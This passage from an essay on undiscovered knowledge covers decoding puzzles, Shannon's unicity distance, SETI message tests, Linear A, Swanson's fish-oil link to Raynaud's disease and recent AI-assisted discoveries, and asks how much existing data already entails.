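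Researchers have also built programs that recover equations from video. *Visual Physics* (2019), which cites the legend of Newton's apple as its inspiration, describes a program that watches a thrown object and recovers the equation for its path, along with its initial horizontal and vertical speeds. *Symbolic Pregression* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) went further, using artificial videos, some of them distorted as if through a strange lens. The system learned to describe each frame with a few numbers, chosen to make the laws of motion as simple as possible, and then searched for short equations connecting those numbers over time. It rediscovered ordinary coordinates even when the picture was distorted.

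These results support the milder half of the argument, that a machine can get from raw pixels to a correct equation of motion without being told where the object is. But an equation for how an object moves falls far short of explaining why it moves that way. Udrescu and Tegmark also supplied much of the prior by building in the preference for simple motion that guided the search.

### The cost of connecting laws to pixels

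Solomonoff induction has to predict the pixels themselves, so a law of gravity alone isn't enough. The program also has to specify a planet, an apple at a certain height, a light source, and a camera that turns light into numbers in a certain order. Some of titotal's readers argued that the rules connecting the laws to the pixels take far more bits than the laws do, and that a method that penalizes every bit equally might assign a higher probability to a world with stranger laws and a simpler connection to the picture.

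Manin (2013), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse*, observes that basic theories since Ptolemy's have combined short laws with starting conditions that can be indefinitely long. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) shows how the starting conditions become long in chaotic systems, where small differences grow rapidly. If an error doubles at every step, predicting one step further to the same accuracy requires one more binary digit of information about the starting point, even when we know the law exactly. The weather that shaped the clouds behind the apple is chaotic, although the apple's fall over a fifteenth of a second isn't.

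Hutter's paper partly counters this. He imagines a program that generates the whole universe, so that it need only specify where in the universe the observer is. Picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, picking the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the laws take. But this count leaves out most of what the program would need to predict the video. It omits random events, which Hutter sets aside at that point in his argument. If chance played any part in how the Earth formed or where an apple tree grew, the program also has to specify how each of the many chance events turned out. It also has to describe the camera.

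A program can reproduce the three frames without any physics by storing the first picture and moving the red patch down by the right number of pixels each time. Replacing this with a law of gravity would save at most the four bits or so that describe how much farther the patch moves the second time. Stating the law, along with the planet and camera it needs, would take far more bits than that. So a reasoner that favors shorter hypotheses would put most of its belief in crude rules about moving patches, and on this evidence it would be right.

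Newton's and Einstein's theories both need connecting rules for the same planet and the same camera, so those rules don't affect the comparison between them. The rules also have to be specified only once. One defender guessed that they might all fit into about a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video would then be plenty, though nobody has done the calculation. More footage helps only if it shows different things, and a thousand more apples would repeat what the first one showed. A video that also followed the Moon would be much more useful. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller, as an inverse-square law requires.

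## Decoding a message without a key

Nobody can list every theory that might explain three frames of a falling apple, so it is hard to say how much more video a system would need to find the right one. Secret codes are easier to analyse. People who know what kind of cipher a sender used can count the possible keys and calculate how much of the message they need to rule out all but one. The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to do this during the Second World War. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, explains that Shannon first developed information theory, which includes the bit and the data processing inequality, in a classified 1945 report on ciphers.

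### How many letters fix a key

In a *simple substitution cipher*, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and uses the same replacements throughout, so every E might become a Q. The list of replacements is the key. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If all are equally probable, identifying the right one takes about 88.4 bits of information.

A reader can decode an English message without its key because most strings of letters aren't English. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because a reader can often guess it from the letters before it. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of English, so a random string of *L* letters has a probability of about 2^(−3.2*L*) of being readable.

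Decoding the message with a wrong key gives something close to a random string. With 2^88.4 keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that produce readable English from a message of *L* letters is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2*L*). For 20 letters this is about 22 million, though many of those keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. For 40 letters it is about one in a trillion. The expected number is one at about 28 letters, where 3.2*L* equals 88.4, and Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*. The text and the reader's knowledge of English leave only one answer if the message is much longer than this, but not if it is much shorter.

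The number of possible solutions falls gradually as the message gets longer. Shannon estimated that 8 letters fit about an eighth of all reasonable English sequences of that length, that 15 letters usually fit quite a number of English fragments, and that 50 letters nearly always have a single solution. He also worked letter by letter through a message in a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. The message began "creases". After four letters, two readings were left, and the true one had a probability of 37%. A perfect reasoner would have bet on the wrong reading at that point, but the fifth letter eliminated it.

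The figure of 28 letters is also less exact than it looks. Diffie points out an arithmetic error in the 1945 report, which gives the key size as about 20 decimal digits instead of about 27. Shannon divided the 20 digits by a redundancy of 0.7 digits per letter and got about 30 letters. The correct key size gives about 38, and the modern figure is 28 only because it uses a higher estimate of English's redundancy.

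The distance also depends on what the reader knows. In 2026 Fangyuan Lin took passages from six novels and found that someone who had the books could identify more than 99% of the distinct 18-letter passages from their encrypted form. Such a reader needs less text because they only have to choose among passages in those books. A reader who knew nothing about English, not even which letters are common, would find every key equally good however much text they had.

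### Ciphers that thought can and can't break

A *one-time pad* is a random key, as long as the message, that the sender uses only once. Each letter of the key sets how far to shift one letter of the message along the alphabet. Suppose someone intercepts the letters WNAIW. If the key was FFFEF, the message was RIVER. If the key was ANHEF, the message was WATER. The two keys were equally probable, so the intercepted letters are not evidence for either message over the other, and the same is true of every other five-letter message. Somebody who thought beforehand that WATER was twice as likely as RIVER should still think so.

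Shannon proved that this kind of secrecy requires a key at least as uncertain as the message. With a one-time pad, each extra letter adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so no amount of ciphertext is enough to determine the message, and the unicity distance is infinite. A superintelligence that intercepted WNAIW would learn only the length of the message. But the protection disappears if the sender uses the same pad twice, because two English messages contain 6.4 bits of redundancy for every 4.7 bits of key, which is enough in principle to recover both.

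Many modern ciphers use a key of only 128 random bits, however long the message is. By the same calculation, about 40 letters of encrypted English contain enough information to determine the key. But a machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so hardly any of that information is usable unless a shortcut exists. Because nobody has proved that there isn't one, a superintelligence would have some chance of breaking a modern cipher, though it could not break a one-time pad.

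### The LessWrong contests

Yudkowsky's story about a message from the stars led to a practical test on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded. A member had argued that people can't decode an arbitrary file by thought alone, because they can always invent many interpretations that fit. Engineers who work out unfamiliar file formats usually change a few bytes, feed the file back to the software and learn from the error messages, but the scientists in the story have no such software.

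In the summer of 2022 another member posted a file with no explanation except a story in which a friend at NASA had sent it. Members could work together and had two weeks to describe the process that generated the file, preferably with a short program that reproduced it. One member posted a complete solution after two days.

The solvers first noticed that every eighth byte took one of only four values. This suggested 64-bit numbers in the format that most computers use for decimals. Read that way, the file contained 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. Several members then noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and that a number was often followed by its own negative. The eventual winner found the whole rule by trying formulas on earlier pairs of numbers.

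The program reads numbers from the front of a list and adds new ones to the end. If the next two numbers, *a* and *b*, are both between −2 and 2, it adds *a* × *b* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*. Otherwise it halves *a* and adds the result. So 1.3 produces 0.65, because the number after it is outside that range, while −0.5 and 0.65 together produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

The winner's program is almost certainly right. It reproduced the file's roughly 134,000 bits exactly, and a program of only a few hundred characters has practically no chance of doing that by accident. This is Shannon's reasoning, with the program in place of the key. Meno's worry about recognition didn't arise, because the solvers could check their answer.

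The contest setter thought the result supported the power of intelligence, but also that the puzzle had been too easy. The number format was standard, and the file contained everything the program had produced, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements from a much larger system. The member who had doubted the story was disappointed by the format, because the original argument had excluded such easy encodings. The contest is good evidence that people can find a rule nobody has told them about, but poor evidence about decoding an unfamiliar number system, because the solvers didn't face one.

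The same setter then posted a much harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, which asked for a short program that generates another file. The setter said that the program was about as long as the first solution and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but that they did not expect anyone to solve it. By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution beneath it. In the first puzzle, each number was a simple function of one or two earlier ones, so solvers could find parts of the rule and build on them. The second program also takes nearly ten minutes to run, or perhaps six seconds in a faster programming language. Even at the faster speed, a solver with one processor could test only about 14,000 guesses a day.

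If the program is as short as the setter said, the file almost certainly has only one short explanation, so solvers lack computation or insight, not data. But the result doesn't establish how hard the puzzle is. The puzzle appeared soon after the first one, and members suspected that people had already lost interest.

The member who had doubted the story also prepared a file of about two megabytes, supposedly from an alien sensor. The data was in groups of seven bits, one of them an error check, with random noise added to every value. Within an hour and a half, one solver had opened the file in an image editor, seen traces of a two-dimensional pattern, kept every fourth group and recognised a bismuth crystal. By the next morning the solver had worked out most of the remaining structure, including a colour filter that the member had modelled on those in ordinary cameras.

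The setter added noise to the picture, in the form of a random number from 0 to 1,676 for each affected pixel. Recording those numbers takes at least 465,000 bytes, and knowing everything about bismuth wouldn't reduce that figure. It could fall only if somebody worked out how the setter's computer had generated the numbers. The setter had first built a stream of readings from many different sensors, then replaced it with a picture. The setter later regretted how easily people can recognise a picture even when they decode it wrongly. The sensor readings would have been a harder test, because a solver might find that one column of numbers rises and falls every few seconds and still be unable to tell whether it records a temperature or a voltage.

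### Messages designed for strangers

Researchers in SETI, the search for signals from other civilisations, have run similar tests with messages meant to be understood. In the early 1960s the astronomer Frank Drake sent nine colleagues a string of binary digits that encoded a picture. Only one replied, with a string that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass. He had evidently worked out the format, though not necessarily the content. An electronics engineer who saw the puzzle in a magazine for amateur codebreakers later solved it. Busch and Reddick ran a blind test in which one of them wrote a message of 75,000 bits and the other decoded it accurately (*Testing SETI Message Designs*, 2009).

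*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes the largest test of this kind. In April 2016 Heller, an astronomer, posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and asked six questions about the imaginary senders, such as how tall they were and how long they lived. The number of digits is the product of three prime numbers, 7, 359 and 757, so a reader trying to arrange them as a picture has very few layouts to choose from. One of these gives seven pages of 359 by 757 dots.

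The first page is a frame that marks the size of the pages. The second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the next lists the first 757 prime numbers, so readers can learn how the message writes numbers. A picture of a wave follows, with two large numbers above it. The first is the wavelength of the radio signal, about 66 cm, measured in a tiny unit that Heller derived from constants of nature. Readers already knew the wavelength in centimetres, so they could divide to find the size of the unit. The page that pictures an alien gives its height as 6.048 × 10³⁴ of these units, or 2.45 metres. Some solvers noticed that the unit was about 2.5 times a standard one that physicists use, but most still got the right heights and distances because they could check against the wavelength.

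By the deadline in early June, 66 individuals or teams had sent in correct solutions, including two school students and several people without a degree. Not all of them decoded the message without help. On 7 May, Heller published three hints, one of which said that the digits formed a black-and-white picture, and somebody posted the solution on a public forum the same day. Submissions were mostly wrong before then and mostly right afterwards. Heller estimates that about half of the correct solutions were fully independent.

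Heller also admits that the questions helped. A solver who hadn't been asked about a typical lifetime might not have guessed that the number above the alien was an age. Many solvers took the second number above the wave to be the time between its crests, which was a sensible reading, but Heller had meant the time the signal had spent travelling to Earth. The digits fit both readings, so the correct one depended on what Heller had meant.

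A project called "A Sign in Space" removed most of that help. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis had written with a programmer and an astronomer. Radio telescopes recorded it, and the organisers released the recordings without hints or questions. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes how volunteers started with 4.8 gigabytes of numbers, compared the signal with the spacecraft's earlier transmissions to find the part that looked unusual, and extracted an image of 8.2 kilobytes. ESA, the European Space Agency, says this took a community of about 5,000 people ten days. The image showed five clusters of white dots on a black background.

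Understanding the image took another year. Volunteers suggested star maps, Morse code and molecules, and many saw animals. One of them, the software engineer Ivi Hasanaj, distinguished decryption, in which the reader must guess a key that the sender withheld, from decoding, in which the message contains its own instructions. He thought a decoder should apply only operations that come from the message, because someone who can rearrange the dots freely can turn them into anything.

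Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli found the answer in June 2024. He suspected that the dots came from a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. He told the SETI Institute that he followed instructions in the message's header and applied one of the simplest such rules, which divides the grid into blocks of four cells and rotates any block that holds a single dot. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The diagrams lasted one step, about a tenth of a second on his screen, before the dots scattered again. A simple rule would almost never turn random dots into five correct chemical diagrams by accident, so the Chaffins had good reason to be confident before the designers confirmed the result.

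Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that Chaffin had experimented with cellular automata for decades and recognised the amino acids from school chemistry. The volunteers still disagree about what the amino acids mean. The sequence could start with them, in which case they seem to break apart and drift through space, or end with them, as scattered material assembles into the ingredients of life. The designers won't say which is right, and de Paulis explains in the Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* that she wanted the message to have several interpretations. Because the designers left the meaning open on purpose, more analysis of the dots can't settle it.

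### Shared conventions and Linear A

These tests help to judge the objection that data favour no conclusion without a prior. None of the solvers knew the message beforehand, but they all knew a lot about how people write messages. They tried binary numbers, standard decimal formats, rectangular pictures and prime numbers because engineers and scientists use them. Chaffin needed to know about cellular automata and amino acids already, but did not need to have seen them combined. So a reader must share conventions with the sender, but can get everything else from the message. A system trained on most of what people have written would know far more conventions than any one solver, which makes the objection weak for messages from people. The tests are weaker evidence about messages from real aliens, because every sender was human.

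Linear A is a human script whose conventions are only partly known. The Minoans of Crete used it from about 1800 to 1450 BC, mostly for short accounts on clay tablets. About 1,400 inscriptions survive, with roughly 7,400 signs in total. No proposed decipherment had won general acceptance by 2025.

Scholars can still pronounce much of it, at least roughly. Greeks on Crete and the mainland later wrote in a related script, Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. Many signs appear in both scripts, and scholars assume the shared signs had similar sounds. They can also read the numbers. Lists of goods often end with a word that sounds like *ku-ro*, followed by a number equal to the sum of the entries above it, so the word almost certainly means "total". But the vocabulary doesn't look Greek, and nobody has convincingly connected it to any other known language.

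Shannon's calculation gives a rough estimate that there is plenty of Linear A text to identify the sounds of its signs, if the language were a known one. Suppose the script had 90 signs for syllables, all of unknown sound. There would be 90 × 89 × … × 1 possible keys, so identifying the right one would take about 459 bits of information. If the language had three bits of redundancy per sign, which is only a guess, about 150 signs would be enough. Lists full of names are less predictable than ordinary prose, so the true figure would be higher, but the corpus is nearly fifty times as long as this estimate requires. The calculation fails for Linear A because it assumes a reader who can tell sense from nonsense in the language.

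Machine methods have run into the same difficulty. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay built a program that matched Linear B words with their Greek equivalents without seeing any translations, and it got about two-thirds of them right. The program needed a list of Greek words, and nobody knows which language's words to use for Linear A. Computers have been more useful on problems that don't depend on knowing the language. In 2020 Michele Corazza and colleagues used one to narrow down the values of Linear A's fraction signs by eliminating combinations inconsistent with the tablets.

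Scholars of Linear A, the script of the Minoan language, mainly lack a known related language. Better analysis could still help if Minoan has a distant relative that nobody has recognised, since a superintelligence could compare it with every recorded language more thoroughly than scholars have. More text of the same kind would help less. In 2025 archaeologists published the longest Linear A inscription yet found, about 119 signs on an ivory sceptre from Knossos, but it has no translation beside it. Etruscan, the language of ancient Tuscany, survives in more than 13,000 inscriptions in an alphabet that scholars can read, but they still don't know the meaning of many of its words because it has no well-documented relative. A tablet with the same passage in Linear A and Egyptian would probably reveal more about the Minoan language than another thousand lists of goods.

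## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: connecting papers nobody had read together

Scholars of Linear A lack a second text to read beside the first, but in other fields one often exists and few people read both. In *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, the library scholar Patrick Wilson (1977) pointed out that old records preserve discoveries that nobody alive has read about, so "much of what is known may be known to no one at all". These answers are explicitly stated, and anyone who opens the right volume will find them.

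In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that published papers can together imply conclusions nobody has written down. One paper supplies half of an argument and another supplies the rest, but no one has read both. He called such conclusions *undiscovered public knowledge*, because every piece is in print but nobody has put the pieces together.

### How Swanson joined two literatures

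Swanson's example was Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers and toes turn white and numb because cold or stress makes their small blood vessels close up. He began by asking what was different about the patients' blood. Specialists had reported that it was often thicker than normal, that its platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) clumped too easily, and that the patients' blood vessels tightened too easily.

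Next he asked what changes those things. Diet researchers with no particular interest in Raynaud's had found that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less sticky and relaxed blood vessels. If A stands for fish oil, B for the state of the blood and vessels, and C for Raynaud's, then researchers in one field had reported that A affects B, and researchers in the other had reported that B affects C. The obvious guess was that fish oil would help with Raynaud's.

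Finally, Swanson checked whether anyone had already made the guess, and found no paper proposing it. In 1987 he compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes in the blood might relieve Raynaud's. Citations did not connect the two groups, so a doctor who followed the references in any of the Raynaud's papers would not have reached the papers on fish oil.

In the 1990s Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser turned part of this method into a computer program, Arrowsmith. The user names two topics, and the program finds papers on each and lists the words and phrases that appear in both sets of titles. The user then reads the papers whose titles contain the promising terms. A search can also start from the disease alone and look for any substance connected to it through some intermediate B. This is more ambitious and produces far more candidates.

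Chains like this are only one form of undiscovered public knowledge. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* also lists hidden refutations, where a paper contradicts a hypothesis that people in another field still believe, and weak pieces of evidence that matter only when someone combines them.

The papers don't entail Swanson's conclusion, although he described the two literatures as logically related. A can affect B, and B can be associated with C, while A does nothing for C. The effect may be too small, B may be a symptom of C rather than a cause, or A may do harm by another route. For example, people with high HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and in the ILLUMINATE trial the drug torcetrapib raised patients' HDL by 72%. The drug's maker stopped the trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it, 93 against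 59 by the final count. The papers supported Swanson's conclusion about fish oil, but somebody still had to test it.

### The trials

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College ran the test and reported their first results in April 1988. Swanson wrote to the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science* that the results supported his main point: literatures whose authors ignore each other's work could be a source of new knowledge.

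The full report is *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. Everyone then took olive oil for five more weeks. At each visit the researchers exposed the patients' hands to air and to water at temperatures down to 10°C, and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in one finger.

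In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, and not in those whose Raynaud's came from another illness, such as scleroderma. Among the primary patients, five of the eleven taking fish oil had no attack at one of the later visits, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil.

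This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers give a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five in eleven with one in nine, meaning a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if fish oil did nothing. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16. The finger blood pressures are stronger evidence. They were 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil than with olive oil in the coldest water (p = 0.02).

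It's also unclear how much Swanson's work influenced the trial. The doctors said they ran it because fish oil helps blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, and Kremer had been testing fish oil in patients with rheumatoid arthritis since the mid-1980s. Specialists might well have reached the idea without Swanson. His method would then deserve less credit, but the evidence that the two literatures contained a correct guess would be just as strong.

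In his second example, in 1988, Swanson listed eleven connections between magnesium and migraine. For example, doctors were already preventing migraine with drugs that limit the entry of calcium into cells, and magnesium does something similar. Migraine attacks may also involve a slow wave of reduced activity that spreads across the brain, and in animal experiments, magnesium had made such waves harder to start. Swanson called these connections neglected rather than undiscovered, and the physiologist Burton Altura had already suggested in 1985 that magnesium might act against migraine.

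Two German trials of magnesium for preventing migraine disagreed in 1996. Andreas Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the last four weeks, attacks had fallen by 41.6% with magnesium and by 15.8% with the placebo. Volker Pfaffenrath and colleagues gave a somewhat smaller dose to some of their 69 patients and found no benefit, with about 29% improving in each group. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. So both of Swanson's best-known guesses have some support from trials, and both sets of trials added information the papers didn't contain, such as which patients benefit and by how much.

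### Why false leads outnumber true ones

We can't tell much from two good guesses about how many bad ones the same method would produce. Ten thousand medical concepts make about 50 million pairs, and doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But naming more substances doesn't make each one treat more diseases. If each still treats about as many as before, the number of true links only doubles, so there are about twice as many false links for every true one.

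An example with invented numbers shows how many false leads a single disease can produce. Suppose papers connect the disease with 50 bodily conditions, such as thick blood, and connect each condition with 200 substances that affect it. That makes 10,000 chains from a substance to the disease. Many chains start from the same substance, so suppose there are only 4,000 different substances, and 500 of them already appear in papers about the disease. The other 3,500 are possible discoveries. If seven of them would help patients, there are 499 false leads for each true one.

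Suppose an expert read the papers behind every candidate and kept 80% of the true leads but only 5% of the false ones. On average, 5.6 true leads and about 175 false ones would remain. Testing them all in trials the size of the fish oil trial would take about 180 trials and 5,800 patients to find five or six treatments.

Longer chains make this much worse. If a substance may affect one thing that affects another that affects the disease, and each thing has 200 others acting on it, the 10,000 chains become two million. As the chains get longer still, almost every substance is connected to almost every disease, so a connection is no evidence that the substance affects the disease.

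One remedy is to favour candidates that reach the disease by several routes, as magnesium does through Swanson's eleven connections. If each route were twice as likely to exist when the treatment works as when it doesn't, and the routes were independent, eleven of them would multiply the odds by 2,048, turning 1:499 into about four to one in favour. But the routes are not independent, since several depend on the same effects of magnesium on cells. Magnesium also takes part in hundreds of reactions in the body and has a very large literature, so it would have several routes to many diseases it doesn't treat.

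A superintelligence would read the papers better than the expert in the example. If it kept as many true leads as the expert but only one false lead in a thousand, it would be left with about six true leads and three or four false ones, which would all be easy to test. That depends on whether the papers contain the facts that distinguish good candidates from bad ones. For many drugs, the deciding facts, such as an unexpected effect on blood pressure, may not be published before the trial.

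### Testing the method on old discoveries

Clinical trials are expensive, so developers in this field, which came to be called literature-based discovery, have mostly tested their programs in other ways. The most common test was to rediscover Swanson's own examples. In 1996 Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay ranked the words and phrases in papers on Raynaud's by frequency and recovered the route to fish oil. Other groups later did the same with their own programs, and also rediscovered Swanson's magnesium example.

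Such rediscoveries prove little. The developers already knew the answer, so they could adjust the settings until it appeared, even without meaning to. Two examples are too few to show how a method would perform on a new disease. A rediscovery also doesn't show how many false leads a method produces. A program that lists all 3,500 candidates will include the seven good ones without distinguishing them from the rest.

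In a better test, the developer gives the program only papers published before a certain year, asks it for new links, and counts how many appear in later papers. This measures false leads as well as successes, but imperfectly. A link can count as a success because its two terms appear together in a later paper, even if that paper reports that the treatment failed. A true link counts as a mistake if nobody has investigated it.

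The strongest tests are experiments on new predictions, which few groups ran. In 2004 Jonathan Wren and colleagues ranked indirect connections in the medical literature and picked out chlorpromazine, an old antipsychotic drug, as a possible treatment for an enlarged heart. When they gave it to rodents along with a drug that enlarges the heart, it reduced the enlargement.

The field's supporters recognised that choosing among the candidate links was the hard part. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) found that Swanson's ideas had received significant attention from library and information scientists, who returned to the same difficulty. The information scientist David Bawden expected, in his 2004 editorial *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge*, that finding such knowledge and assessing its relevance would be a major challenge for decades. Smalheiser wrote in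 2012 that the field most urgently needed objective measures of which links are interesting.

### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Language models can judge candidates differently, by reading the papers instead of only counting words in them. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank those that remain. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, provided one of its first tests.

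His team studies *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage carries its DNA in a protein shell, and a tail attached to the shell grips the bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect, and most phages can infect only a few kinds. The team was interested in cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that live inside bacteria and build their own shells but no tails. The same cf-PICIs turn up in many species of bacteria, and the team wanted to know how they get from one species to another.

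The team had spent years on the question and found the answer by experiment, but had not yet published it. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, describe putting the question to the co-scientist. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding that the shells can join with tails from many different phages, and that each kind of tail takes them into the bacteria it can grip. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

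The objection is that a key piece was already in print. In 2023 the team published a paper on how these elements steal phage tails to spread, and the co-scientist was given that paper to read. A participant in an online discussion, *sparks of original thought*, concluded from this that the system had combined what it was given rather than produced a new idea. Penadés himself accepts that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system put them together.

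This makes the case very similar to Swanson's. The papers stated that the elements take tails from phages, and that tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter. The system inferred that the elements cross between species by using the tails of different phages. Experiments had confirmed this before the system was asked, so its answer didn't lead to the discovery.

The scientists had the same papers, including one they had written, and still needed years to find the answer. One possible reason is that in 2023 they thought the elements could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist may have reached the answer quickly because it overlooked a restriction the experts believed in. If so, its success was partly luck, because most restrictions that experts believe in are real.

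This was a better test than rediscovering the fish oil link, because the full answer had not been published. But it was only one question, and the people who chose it knew it had a good answer. The system also offered four other hypotheses. Penadés thought they all made sense, and his team began working on one they had never considered. A hypothesis that makes sense to an expert has passed the kind of filter in the invented example, but it may still be false.

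### The sketchbook of 1808

The second case comes from history, where researchers can't run experiments but can sometimes find another document. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026, shortly before its release. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) first describes how he used it to correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook. The model checked the handwriting against the arithmetic: quantities multiplied by prices have to give the subtotals, and the subtotals have to add up, so a misread figure makes a sum fail. The corrections therefore followed largely from what was already on the pages.

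He then gave the model a problem he thought was impossible. Yale's Beinecke Library owns an unsigned sketchbook of a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours, and only three of those are dated. Humphries had been trying since 2022 to find out who made it. Thousands of people travelled that route, and few of their papers survive. He gave the model images of the book and the names of two men he had wondered about.

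The model answered in 22 minutes. According to CzechCrunch's *Jako nejlepší detektiv na světě*, it rejected both of his suggestions because the men were elsewhere when the three dated drawings were made. It proposed the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat whose family had fled the Revolution and who had become a British army officer. Humphries had never heard of him.

The model had assembled the case from sources unrelated to the sketchbook. The Montreal fur trader Joseph Frobisher noted in his diary that Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808, and the artist drew the falls at what is now Ottawa two days later. A letter in a collection published about a century ago mentioned a meeting with Chabot at Fort St. Joseph, which the artist also drew. A footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 dissertation on noble families in exile cited Chabot's travel journal. The model recommended ordering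 a copy from Cleveland State University, which holds the journal on microfilm.

Frobisher's diary alone could not have settled the question. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) reports that the entry also names two fur traders, William McGillivray and William McKay, who left with Chabot, so the dates fit all three. The sketchbook opens with a view of the Newfoundland coast from a ship, which suits a newcomer better than an established trader. But before anyone read the journal, Chabot was only the best-supported candidate.

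Humphries ordered the copy, along with an earlier part of the journal from a family archive in France. The journal is in the same unusual hand as the sketchbook's captions, with capitals that run forward under the line and long-tailed d's that curl back around the word. The route and dates also matched. On 18 June 1808 the writer described arriving at Fort St. Joseph and wrote "I made a sketch", then described a view that matches one of the drawings.

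According to the sources, Chabot had left Montreal on a certain day, someone had met him at the fort, and a journal existed. The model inferred that he was the artist and predicted that the journal would show it. Humphries confirmed this by reading the journal, which the model had not seen. The entry of 18 June was already on microfilm, so someone had to fetch a document but did not have to observe anything new about 1808.

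Even with the journal as evidence, the model kept describing it as an anonymous journal attributed to Chabot, since it is unsigned and doesn't mention every drawing. Humphries thinks this excessive caution comes from training on mathematical proofs, where any gap is an error. The caution was partly justified, though. The handwriting and the entry of 18 June firmly connect the sketchbook to the journal, but the journal's connection to Chabot rests on his family's archive and on how well his known movements fit. Together, this evidence makes a strong case, and historians rarely get a better one for an unsigned work. Yale's catalogue still listed the artist as unknown in late November.

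Humphries wrote that a human would be unlikely to repeat what the model did. unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026) reports that he later told an interviewer that people could have done it, but that the sources the model consulted mention hundreds of names and checking each one would take years. The two remarks are compatible, because few historians would spend years on a little-known sketchbook. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* quotes him as saying that, without a name, "it is almost impossible to know where to start looking". In terms of Meno's puzzle, the right answer was easy to recognise once the journal arrived, and the hard part was knowing what to look for.

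The fields were as divided as the ones Swanson found. In an interview reported in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, 200 yılı aşan gizemi çözdü*, Humphries said that a historian of the French exiles knew about the journal but had used it for something unrelated to the sketchbook, and that historians of the fur trade would never read such a dissertation. AI systems have found forgotten solutions to mathematical problems in old papers for similar reasons.

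Humphries also gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the same task. It named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the journal, so Humphries had a name but no way to check it. When he asked GPT-6.2 Astra who wrote other documents, it did less well and offered only cautious guesses. He chose to write about the sketchbook because that search worked, so the case can't show how often such searches succeed.

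## Mathematical problems whose answers follow from the axioms

Mathematicians can prove a statement without gathering new data. They start from *axioms*, basic statements they agree to accept, and count a further statement as proved when it follows from the axioms by steps of logic. The standard axioms fit on a page and have hardly changed since the 1920s. Anything that follows from them is an entailed answer, though finding the proof can take centuries. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994.

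Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for mathematical problems of this kind. Questions about whole numbers don't require observations, so Kelly's objection that the necessary observations don't exist doesn't apply to them. A reasoner who can't answer such a question has usually run out of time or ideas.

### The scandal of deduction

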